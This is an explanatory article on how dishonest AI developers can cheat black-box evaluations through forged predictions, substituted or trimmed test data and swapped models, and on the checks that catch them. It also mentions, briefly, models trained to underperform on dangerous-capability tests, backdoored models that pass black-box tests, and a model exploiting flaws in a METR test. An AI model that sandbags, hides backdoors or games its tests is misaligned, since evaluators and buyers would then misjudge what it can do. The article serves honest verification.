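# Untrusted model developers in black-box evaluation: false predictions, substituted test data and swapped models

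## What does a black-box test take on the developer's word?

In a black-box test, the tester sends inputs to an AI model and sees its outputs, but not its parameters, the learned numbers that determine those outputs. Outsiders usually test commercial AI systems this way because the companies that build them seldom share the parameters. The developer usually runs the model during the test and stands to gain from the result. A dishonest developer can return answers that the model didn't compute, so the tester has to take the developer's word that the answers came from the model.

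Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022) made this worry an explicit threat model in *pvCNN*, which deals with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a family of models that recognise images. They observed that black-box testing "opens a door for untrusted model developers to cheat in testing". Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, also assume that the model owner may lie, and they cover tests of harmlessness and fairness as well as accuracy.

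### Accuracy and its margin of error

The simplest model to test is a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph and picks one label from a fixed list, say "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The tester needs a labelled test set, which is a collection of inputs with their correct labels. Accuracy is the share of those inputs for which the model's prediction matches the correct label. A classifier that gets 400 of 500 photographs right has an accuracy of 80%.

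A different 500 photographs would have given a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger imagined population of items, and gives the standard error of a score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ right-or-wrong items as

$$\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}.$$

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500} \approx 0.018$, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The formula assumes that the items are independent, which they are not when several questions concern the same passage. On one reading test, Miller found a standard error three times as large as this formula gives.

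All of this concerns sampling error. Suppose the developer changes 50 of the 100 wrong answers to right ones before reporting them. The score rises to 90%, and the standard error falls to 1.3 points, so the false score looks more precise than the true one. Calculating error bars more carefully doesn't help, because the calculation starts from the reported answers.

Language models write free text, so somebody also has to mark the answers. Couteau and colleagues write the marked result for an input $x$ as $f(x) = \phi(x, M(x))$, where $M$ is the model and $\phi$ is the marking rule. The rule might compare the output with a known answer or use a human judge's rating of the output's safety. For a classifier, $\phi$ gives 1 when the prediction equals the label and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average of $f$ over the test set.

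### Why neither side can check the other

The obvious remedy is for the tester to run the model. This is easy with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Other developers refuse to share their parameters, for legitimate reasons. Parameters are valuable intellectual property, and Weng and colleagues point out that parameters also retain traces of the training data, which may be sensitive. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) also cite the size of the investment and the danger of misuse. They know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted parameters to keep a test secret.

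The opposite remedy is for the tester to publish the test data so that anybody can repeat the test. But a developer who has seen the data can tailor a model to it, and some data, such as medical images, should not be made public. Even if the tester doesn't publish the questions, running the test reveals them to the developer, because they reach its servers as plain text. OpenAI recognises this problem in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks.

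The developer keeps the model secret and the evaluator keeps the test secret, each for an honest reason. A developer's refusal to open the model is therefore no warning sign, since honest and dishonest developers will both refuse. The developer, in turn, has to trust that the hidden test is fair and its labels are correct.

In practice, testers rely on the developer's assurances for what they cannot check. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 and published a list of the statements it had relied on. OpenAI had told METR, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed them to be true. The report gives no reason to think that any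 of them was false, but a tester cannot verify such statements by sending inputs and reading outputs.

Commercial testing services still rely on the developer's word. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance tools for AI systems in operation, a typical evaluation report records the model, the test and the result, but its integrity depends on the developer's own reporting. None of the three vendors in the survey cryptographically signs its results.

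### The parties in pvCNN

Weng and colleagues imagine an online marketplace where a developer advertises an image classifier to paying customers. The marketplace invites outsiders to test the model on their own pictures and publishes the results for future buyers. The design requires much more trust in some of these parties than in others.

| Party | Part in the test | What Weng and colleagues assume |
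|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owns the model and runs the first, private part of it | May lie about results, and may try to learn the test data |
| Testers | Supply pictures and their labels | Willing to help, with correct labels |
| Service provider | An outside company with powerful computers that runs the rest of the model and counts the correct answers | May compute wrongly, try to steal data, or collude with the developer |
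| Public platform | Publishes the scores and the evidence for them | Honest, and nobody can tamper with its records |
| Users | Read the score later, when deciding whether to buy | Honest |

The design has to serve a user who arrives after the test, perhaps months later, and whom nobody could identify in advance. The developer and testers may be offline by then, so the user cannot rely on evidence that convinced a tester in a live exchange. The user needs evidence on the platform that anyone can check alone. Weng and colleagues provide this using encryption and cryptographic proofs, which keep both the pictures and the private part of the model hidden.

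Their threat assumption about the developer is short. It may output meaningless predictions, or it may use arbitrary test data or an arbitrary model.

The scheme also relies on assumptions about the testers and the platform. Testers encrypt their pictures, but the labels can be public. A developer who can read the labels could copy them and report a perfect score without running any model, so the proofs alone must prevent this. The scheme also assumes, for convenience, that the platform is honest. Weng and colleagues suggest that a marketplace wants to protect its reputation, which is plausible, but a marketplace that takes a share of each sale also has a reason to favor high scores. The threat model doesn't cover a tester who colludes with the developer by sharing the pictures beforehand.

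The proofs also don't cover poisoned or backdoored models. A backdoored model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign, and then gives the answer its attacker wants. A proof could still correctly show that such a model scored 80%. To catch these flaws, Weng and colleagues rely on the variety of data that many testers bring. However, *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, rates black-box tests as unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. Weng and colleagues also mention sensitive samples, which are inputs chosen to expose later changes to a model, as a complement to varied test data.

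### Three claims in one number

A developer who publishes "80% on this test" is claiming that the inputs were the ones the tester supplied, that the model was the one named, and that this model computed the outputs from those inputs. Each claim corresponds to one part of the threat assumption in *pvCNN*.

Take the classifier that truly gets 400 of 500 pictures right, and a developer who wants to advertise 90%.

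- The developer can report the correct label for 50 pictures that the model got wrong. These are forged predictions, outputs that the model did not compute from the given inputs.
- It can remove 50 pictures that the model got wrong and put in 50 that it gets right. This is data substitution. Every reported answer is now genuine, but the tester's data set is no longer the one behind the score.
- It can run a larger and better classifier that really does get 450 right. This is a model swap. The inputs and outputs are in order, and the score belongs to a model that the customer will not receive.

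Each route produces the same score, 450 out of 500, so the tester can't tell from the score which one the developer took. A safeguard for one claim may therefore do nothing for the others. For example, a tester who confirms that the developer used the right pictures still doesn't know which model was run on them.

Even if the claim about the model is true on the day of the test, it can be false a week later. A customer buys access to whatever model the provider (the party that serves the model over a network, often the developer itself) is running at the time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Most published extensive safety results, but none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one those results described.

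### Fixing a file in advance

A commitment, one basic tool against later changes, is a short published value that fixes a file without revealing it. The easiest way to make one is with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Under the common hash function SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 string, or to recover an unpredictable file from its string.

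Before the test, the tester can add a long random number to the file of pictures and labels, compute the hash of the whole, and publish the hash. In a later dispute, the tester shows the file and the random number to a referee, who recomputes the hash. If even one pixel has changed, the hashes will not match. The random number prevents the developer from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file held only one label out of ten, the developer could hash all ten possibilities and see which one matched. The developer can commit to its file of parameters in the same way, and then cannot pass off another file as the original.

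In *pvCNN*, the testers commit to their data and the developer commits to the model before proving starts. These commitments are algebraic rather than plain hashes, so a proof can refer to the committed data and model without revealing them.

On its own, though, a commitment fixes a file without showing what the developer did with it. A developer could commit to one model, run another, and report answers that came from neither. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on memory systems for language models, acknowledges that the hashes and signatures in its own reporting scheme expose changes to the released files but do not stop a malicious reporter from inventing a run or using answers they already know. A commitment can therefore fix the inputs and the model, but verifying the outputs requires something more.

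### Who gains from a false score

The most obvious motive for overstating a model's accuracy is to sell it. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which sold a classifier for telling AI-written text from human writing. Workado advertised the classifier as "98 percent" accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, on a task with two possible answers. The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations. The complaint also suggests how such a gap can arise without forged outputs. It alleges that the model was trained to work well only on academic writing, and such a detector might do well on essays but fail on blog posts.

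A place on a leaderboard is worth money too. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reported that one leading company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. Even if every result was genuine, selecting the best one inflates the score. If 27 classifiers, all with a true accuracy of 80%, were each tested on a fresh set of 500 items, the best score would average about 83.6% by luck alone.

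After the test, a provider can save money by switching to a cheaper model. Large models are expensive to run, and customers see only the answers. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes the temptation for an unscrupulous provider to make this switch while still charging for the premium model. The published score can be accurate, but the provider defrauds customers by serving them a different model from the one tested.

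Developers sometimes want a low score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, because a high score may bring restrictions or delay a release. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues for keeping such tests secret, since a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

In these cases, an evaluator's conclusion can depend on figures from the developer. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the company's servers to estimate the length of software tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on whether METR counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that the model fell short of the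 "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

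## How can a developer report predictions its model never made?

The crudest way to forge a model's predictions is to submit labels without running the model. If a tester sends 500 pictures and the developer returns 500 labels, nothing in the list shows where the labels came from. The developer may have chosen them at random, copied the tester's answer key, or got them from a better classifier or a team of people. A developer who also grades the test can report a score without producing any labels.

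How much each forgery earns depends on the number of classes, $k$. Suppose every class is equally common in the test set.

| What the developer reports | Expected accuracy | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | $1/k$ | 10% |
| The same label every time | $1/k$ | 10% |
| Labels copied from the answer key | 100% | 100% |
| Answers from another source | The accuracy of that source | Varies |
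| An invented score, with no answers | Whatever the developer likes | Whatever the developer likes |

A label picked uniformly at random from $k$ classes matches the true one with probability $1/k$, whatever the true label is. A developer who reports the same label every time scores that class's share of the test set, which can be far more than $1/k$ if the classes are uneven. If 95% of a set of medical scans come from healthy patients, answering "healthy" every time scores 95%. The tester can work out this score before the test by counting its own labels.

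Because copying the whole answer key would look suspicious, a careful forger runs the real model, compares its answers with the key and corrects only as many mistakes as needed. For example, a developer can raise accuracy from 80% to 90% on a 500-question test by changing 50 answers. Each changed answer adds at most one correct item, so raising accuracy by 10 percentage points requires false answers on at least 10% of the test, and a tester can look for them.

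Researchers worried about answers from another source before *pvCNN*. In *SafetyNets* (2017), Ghodsi, Gu and Garg asked how a client could know that a cloud company had run a neural network correctly, since a lazy company might use a simpler model and a malicious one might alter the results. In *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (2019, also listed as *Uncheatable Machine Learning Inference*), Canim, Kundu and Payne considered a middleman who charges for a good supplier's classifications but gets them somewhere cheaper. One of their remedies is to send the same inputs to the middleman and to the supplier, who is assumed to be honest. If the supplier's model always gives the same output for the same input, one difference exposes the fraud. Where exact comparison is impossible, they suggest comparing the two accuracies, which is a weaker test because two classifiers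 can both score 80% while failing on different pictures.

### When meaningless answers pay

Weng and colleagues include meaningless predictions in their list of what an untrusted developer might output. Against a tester who keeps the labels secret and does the marking, these are a poor investment. Reporting answers with no model behind them pays only if the developer marks its own work, knows the labels, faces a faulty grader or wants a low score. (The lopsided test set is an exception, but an easy one to spot.)

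In *pvCNN* the labels can be public, so the design's security against forged predictions rests entirely on its cryptographic proofs of computation.

Faulty graders are a practical problem too. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that automatic graders have given top marks to answers unrelated to the question. Benchmark builders have since begun testing their graders on worthless submissions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that a program returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The paper also provides a checklist for sound grading, which reduced the overestimate of agents' performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by 33 percentage points. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presented grading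 models that resist contentless answers.

The problem persists. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an empty submission that received a perfect score even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked it invalid. The obvious fix is to run the validity check first and score only submissions that pass. More generally, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes scoring an agent that does nothing and dropping any headline metric on which that agent isn't clearly worse than a reference agent. In that project's own database conversion work, an empty answer had beaten the real agent on every headline metric published until then.

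*Navital Gym* (2026), a set of office tasks from Indian workplaces, requires scripted agents that read nothing to score no more than 25%. On 50 payment tasks, two such agents solved none and a third solved two. But on a public set of tax tasks, a script that reads everything but makes two careless mistakes still scored 80%. *ARE-bench* (2026) has a stricter check, which requires fabricated work that looks complete but contains false content to score clearly below real attempts.

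These checks take little effort, and a tester can run them without the developer's help. They don't catch a developer who submits correct answers from a source other than the model, because a sound grader will give those answers full marks.

### Forging a low score

A developer can fake a low score to stay under a danger threshold more easily than they can fake a high one. They can lower the score by replacing some of the model's answers without checking them, because most are right, whereas raising it requires finding out which answers are wrong.

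A developer whose ten-class model has 80% accuracy can lower its score to 60% by replacing about 129 of 500 answers with random different labels. Each replacement loses 0.8 correct answers on average and gains only $0.2/9 \approx 0.02$. A score of 60% looks much more natural than the 10% expected from guessing every answer at random, which would make people doubt the results of a supposedly capable model.

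The developer can also get a low score without forging anything, by training or instructing the model to fail. The model then computes the bad answers itself, and re-running it produces them again. A check for forged predictions therefore can't replace an assurance like the one METR got from OpenAI, that the company had not suppressed relevant capabilities.

Fairness tests give developers a similar reason to lower a reported number. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study the gap between two groups in the rate of favorable decisions, such as approved loans. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a developer can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

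They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what the regulators would have found. The case shows why a company might clean up only the part of its output that an inspector sees, although it didn't involve testing a classifier.

### Re-running a random sample

A tester doesn't have to re-run a whole test to find forged predictions. Spot-checking works as follows:

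1. The tester sends the developer all the inputs, without labels.
2. The developer fixes its predictions, either by handing them all over or by publishing a commitment to them.
3. Only then does the tester pick $q$ inputs at random.
4. The tester runs the model on those inputs and compares the results with the developer's predictions. If the model is deterministic, one mismatch is enough to reject the report.

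Suppose the developer forged a share $d$ of the predictions, each different from the model's own answer. A single random check misses the forgeries with probability $1-d$, so all $q$ checks miss them with probability $(1-d)^q$. The chance of catching the developer is therefore

$$1-(1-d)^q.$$

With $d = 5\%$ and $q = 60$, the chance of detection is about 95%. As a rule of thumb, 95% detection takes about $3/d$ checks: 29 if the developer forged 10% of the answers, and 299 if it forged 1%. The size of the test hardly matters, so 29 re-runs will usually catch a developer whether it forged 50 answers out of 500 or 50,000 out of 500,000.

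The developer must submit its predictions before learning which inputs the tester will re-run. Otherwise, it can answer those honestly and forge the rest. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies spot-checks to outsourced training of language models, requires the provider to seal its records before anyone draws the random numbers. It also gives an exact formula for the detection rate when the tester never picks the same item twice. In the example with 60 checks, avoiding repeats raises the detection rate from about 95% to 96% if the test has 500 items.

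*SciCheck* (2026) tested the formula on training records, where a verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of a training run. When 10% of the segments were fabricated, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the dishonest runs would pass. In the experiments, 31–49% passed. In the worst group, 22 of 45 passed, and in 21 of those cases none of the ten segments drawn was fabricated. The checks themselves worked, but the draws were unlucky and ten were too few. When half the segments were fabricated, no run passed.

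*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that such odds understate the deterrent, because a cheater must act without knowing what the client will check, and being caught once destroys trust permanently. This is plausible for a company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a seller who can return to a marketplace under another name.

Spot-checks often miss very small forgeries. In the fairness example, the developer changed only two of 400 answers. Sixty checks would find at least one of them about a quarter of the time, and a tester who wanted 95% detection would have to re-run 311 of the 400. On an accuracy test, two changed answers would move the score by at most half a percentage point, which is usually too little to matter, but they can decide a pass or fail if the model is just over a limit.

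### Proving a claimed score

Genuine answers on one sample don't establish how well the model does on inputs of that kind in general. In September 2026, Couteau and colleagues worked out how few resources a tester needs to verify a claim about general performance with help from a developer it doesn't trust. Their method is an interactive proof of proximity, in which a verifier with few resources (the tester) exchanges messages with a more powerful prover (the developer) and decides whether a claim is approximately true.

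"Approximately" here means that the verifier should accept if the true accuracy is within $\varepsilon_c$ of the claimed figure and reject if it is more than $\varepsilon_f$ away. Either decision is acceptable between those limits. The difference, $g = \varepsilon_f - \varepsilon_c$, is the tolerance gap. For example, a verifier that accepts discrepancies of up to 1 point and rejects those above 6 has a gap of 5 points. The basic definition requires the right decision at least two times in three, and the verifier can improve on that with more samples and checks.

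A tester working alone needs on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With the developer's help, the tester still draws about $1/g^2$ fresh inputs, but the developer runs the model on them and reports the results. The tester checks that the average result is close to the claimed score, then re-evaluates the model on only about $1/g$ inputs from this sample. This is enough because a large error in the average requires many false answers.

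The phrase "on the order of" leaves out large constants. For a gap of 5 points, $1/g^2$ is 400, but under the paper's formula the developer must evaluate nearly 8,000 inputs, even if the tester tolerates a one-in-three chance of error. On a sample of that size, a claim that is too far from the truth can pass the averaging step only if more than 1.25% of the answers are false. By the spot-check formula, the tester then catches such a claim 95% of the time with about 240 re-evaluations.

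Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce these numbers of evaluations by more than a constant factor. They also prove that the tester still needs about $1/g^2$ fresh samples, however many messages the two sides exchange, unless the true rate is close to 0 or 100%. The developer's help therefore saves a hospital work on running and marking the model but doesn't reduce the number of scans it has to collect. Rates near zero take fewer samples to check. If a developer claims that a model never gives harmful answers, about 300 inputs are enough to catch a true rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

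Plain spot-checking already uses as few evaluations as possible. The more elaborate protocols mainly shorten the messages, which matters when a public program generates the test inputs from a short random seed, so nobody has to send the inputs. In that setting the tester needs only about $1/g$ calls to the generator, but the result applies only to generated data. A tester with real pictures gains little from the more elaborate protocols.

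### Graders who disagree

A strict spot-check would be unfair if people mark the answers. Two honest graders can differ on whether a reply is harmful, and a single mismatch would then condemn an honest developer. Couteau and colleagues allow the developer's grader and the tester's grader to disagree completely on a share $\rho$ of the inputs and by at most $\gamma$ on the rest, with scores running from 0 to 1. Their average disagreement is then at most

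$$\kappa = \rho + (1-\rho)\gamma.$$

The protocol works if $g > 2\kappa$. The factor is two because disagreement can make an honest claim look wrong by $\kappa$ and a false one look better by $\kappa$.

To check the claim, the tester first has the developer state the total of its scores on the sample. The developer then divides the sample in two and states a subtotal for each half. The tester picks one half at random, the developer divides that half again, and so on until one answer is left, which the tester's own grader marks. The developer has to state both subtotals before it learns which half comes next, so it can't put the error in the half it knows the tester will skip. The tester repeats this many times and rejects the claim if its grader's scores differ from the developer's too often.

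The number of evaluations needed rises quickly as the graders disagree more. If the graders give only yes-or-no marks and differ on 2% of inputs, the gap must be more than 4 points. At a gap of 5 points, only 1 point of useful separation remains, so both sides need roughly 25 times as many evaluations as they would with identical graders.

The protocol takes the limit on disagreement between the two graders as given and certifies the average under the developer's grader. A developer with a lenient grader therefore has a reason to persuade the tester that large disagreements are normal. The tester should measure the disagreement independently, for example by having both graders mark the same practice answers before the test.

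### Where the true answers come from

All of these checks assume that the tester can get the model's real answer to a chosen input. The tester can run its own copy of a model with public parameters, but it has to query the developer's server if the model is proprietary. A developer who forged answers can store them and return them again, so the spot-check will pass however many pictures the tester picks.

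Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove a version of this for fairness audits. An auditor who sees only the company's audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness limit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes an earlier framework that avoided the problem by assuming that a platform can't change an answer once it has given it. But a developer can meet that condition by giving the same false answer every time.

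Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add a second source that the company doesn't control, such as observations from its ordinary user interface. The two sources needn't match perfectly. In an experiment on census data, the auditor linked them by guessing people's gender from their names, which was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checking and detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor must estimate the link's error rate from outside data, because a company that supplies this figure can inflate it to hide its changes.

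In an accuracy test, the tester could get a second source of answers by sending some of the test pictures through an anonymous customer account, then compare them with the answers the developer reported. To pass, a developer who forged answers would have to recognise those pictures or give every customer the forged answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes another approach, which uses the auditor's private knowledge of which answers are likely. This can expose strange answers, but not labels copied from the answer key, because those would look plausible.

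Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the provider which answers the auditor will check. The provider must answer a large set of questions and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries are read. The auditor also plants a few questions whose answers it already knows from another source.

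An example audit hides 400 questions among 2,000, with five planted questions that the provider fails to recognise 80% of the time. By their formulas, a provider hiding a one-point gap would change 220 of the 2,000 answers, and the auditor would catch it about 37% of the time. In an ordinary audit, where two changes are enough, the chance of detection is about 2%. But the 220 changes assume that the provider wants to be at least 95% sure of passing. A provider that accepts roughly even odds could change about 10 answers, and the chance of detection would fall to 2%.

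The other assumption is that the model stays the same throughout. Couteau and colleagues state that their framework does not cover an owner who changes the model after learning the test inputs. Such an owner could add a lookup table that returns the correct label for each test picture. Even a tester with direct access to the server would then find that the model's outputs match every copied label. Committing to the original parameters beforehand helps only if the tester can also make sure the re-run uses those parameters and nothing else.

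## How can test data be replaced, trimmed or learned in advance?

A score can mislead even when the model produced every answer, because the score also depends on which questions the developer counts. Suppose a tester supplies 1,000 labelled items and the model gets 800 right. A developer who wants to advertise more than 80% can tamper with the test by replacing items, removing some of them, or training the model on them in advance.

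- It can run the model on other, easier items and present the result as the score on the tester's items.
- It can leave out items that the model got wrong. Dropping 150 of the 200 failures leaves 800 right answers out of 850, or 94.1%.
- It can get hold of the items before the test and fit the model to them, for instance by training on them together with their labels. The model may then get all 1,000 right.

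A developer who replaces or drops test items makes the report false, because the score no longer comes from the test named in the report. If the developer fits the model to the test instead, every detail of the report can be correct. The score still misleads buyers, who read it as a forecast for new items, on which the model may score only 80%. Re-running the model on the same items would just confirm the reported score.

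If the true accuracy is $a$ and the developer drops a share $d$ of the items, all of them failures, the reported accuracy is

$$\frac{a}{1-d}.$$

Trimming test data inflates a strong model's score more than a weak model's. Dropping 15% of the items, all of them ones the model got wrong, raises a score of 80% by 14 points but a score of 20% by only 3.5 points.

### Omissions in the open

Developers sometimes have a good reason to leave test items out. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real bug in open-source software. In *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 of them. It listed the other 23 and explained that their solutions did not reliably pass on its machines. Readers can therefore work out that GPT-5's score on all 500 would have been between about 71.5%, if it had failed all 23, and 76.1%, if it had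 solved them all.

Leaving out some of the tasks was fairly common, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research institute Epoch AI runs the test of that name. Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later models, and Epoch itself uses 484. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch omits could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it changed GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1.

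If a task's own solution fails, the task is broken for every model, so the developer can exclude it before running any model. In the 94.1% example, the developer chose the 150 items to omit after seeing the model fail them. A buyer who sees only the percentage can't tell these two cases apart. With the number of items and the reason for each omission, the buyer could at least calculate the worst case.

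### Four remedies

Testers can block all three kinds of tampering, but they need several safeguards to do it.

1. The tester commits to the data before the test. If the developer must report its answers item by item, a referee can later check them against the committed file, which stops substitution. A tester who commits to each item separately can open a few for inspection and keep the rest secret.
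2. Every item counts. The tester divides the number of right answers by the number of items in the committed file and marks missing answers as wrong, which stops trimming.
3. The data stay hidden from the developer until the test, which stops it from fitting the model to them. Hiding the labels also makes trimming harder, because the developer has to guess which answers are wrong. The model's own confidence in each answer is a useful clue, though, so this is no substitute for counting every item.
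4. The tester collects fresh data after the developer has fixed the model. This stops fitting even if every earlier test set has leaked.

A tester who counts every item has to include those that the developer's server never answers. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 290 mathematics problems, 10 of them kept producing server errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch retried each at least ten times and then marked it wrong. This can be harsh on an honest developer with an unreliable server. But if a tester drops unanswered items, a developer can make its server fail on the questions it expects to get wrong. If 2% of the items are dropped and the model would have failed all of them, a score of 80% rises to 81.6%.

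Fresh test data work only if the model stays fixed. Couteau and colleagues suggest that when a program generates the test items, its random seed should come from a public event that neither side can predict, such as a lottery draw.

OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* shows how easily a model can change during a test without any bad intent. OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of new research problems in mathematics, on a model it was still training. The model solved two at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. OpenAI plausibly presents this as a sign of growing ability, but an outsider who saw only the final result couldn't distinguish general improvement from training aimed at those problems.

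### Why a private test wears out

A tester who sends a private test to the developer's own service gives the developer every question. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this risk as disclosing "the test" to the "tested". The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it can pay people to label the pictures or solve the problems, and then train on the results.

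The tester can therefore count on a question being secret only the first time it is asked. A tester with 1,000 private items can run four tests of 250 unused items each, but the standard error of an 80% score doubles from about 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

A tester can avoid the problem entirely if someone other than the developer can run the model. For data security, Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, instead of the developer's own service. The model had done equally well on both services on public benchmarks. For a closed model, the tester can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language test, lists this among the proposed remedies, but the tester again has to trust the developer. The alternatives are encryption and sealed hardware, which Google DeepMind tried in OpenMined's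 pilot.

### Learning from scores alone

A developer can learn about a hidden test without seeing its labels if the tester allows enough submissions. In the simplest case, the developer changes one answer, resubmits, and checks whether the score goes up.

The organisers of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran a yearly contest for image classifiers. Teams sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned only a score. The rules, restated in a notice of May 19 (ImageNet, 2015), allowed two submissions a week. A second notice two weeks later reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, a period in which the rules would have allowed about 48 submissions.

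The organisers said a team could gain in two ways, by submitting many slightly different models and keeping the one that happens to score best, and by using the scores to decide which methods to develop further. The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. If 200 equally good models made unrelated mistakes on a test of 100,000 pictures, the size of ImageNet's, picking the best one would lower the error rate by about 0.18 percentage points through luck alone. Similar models make mostly the same mistakes, so Baidu's gain from luck was probably smaller than that, and smaller than its 0.22-point lead over Google. The gain from using test scores to guide research is much harder to estimate.

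The organisers declared the Baidu team's results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu's inquiry found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit, and the company dismissed Ren Wu, the lead author, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless". He argued that the limit applied to each person, so five authors could submit about 260 times in all, as quoted in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. Even on that reading, the team could have made only ten submissions a week, and it made more than 40 in five days in March.

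### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians and kept unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark at about the same time, but did not say who could see the problems. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved.

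After complaints in January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50, still in preparation, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch accepted that it should have told contributors more. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also reported a verbal agreement with Epoch that OpenAI would not train on the material. Epoch's lead mathematician said that Epoch could not vouch for the o3 score until it had tested the model on the withheld set. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

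McAleese's denial covers more than the verbal agreement. A company that keeps a promise not to train on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model, as Baidu's team could with ImageNet. OpenAI's announced scores came from a set of 180 problems, while Epoch's later scores came from a set of 290. Epoch gives this as one possible reason the results differed.

The withheld solutions make it possible to check whether a model learned the answers in advance, since such a model should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

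| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, the models did more than twice as well on the withheld problems as on the shared ones, the opposite of what advance knowledge would produce. Epoch reported "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. But the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a small unfair advantage. Testing a model whose developer had access to neither group would show how much the two differ in difficulty.

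On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on those whose solutions were withheld. Epoch found neither of that model's gaps statistically significant. With only 53 withheld solutions, the standard error of the ten-point gap is about 7.5 points, so this check would often miss an advantage smaller than 15 points.

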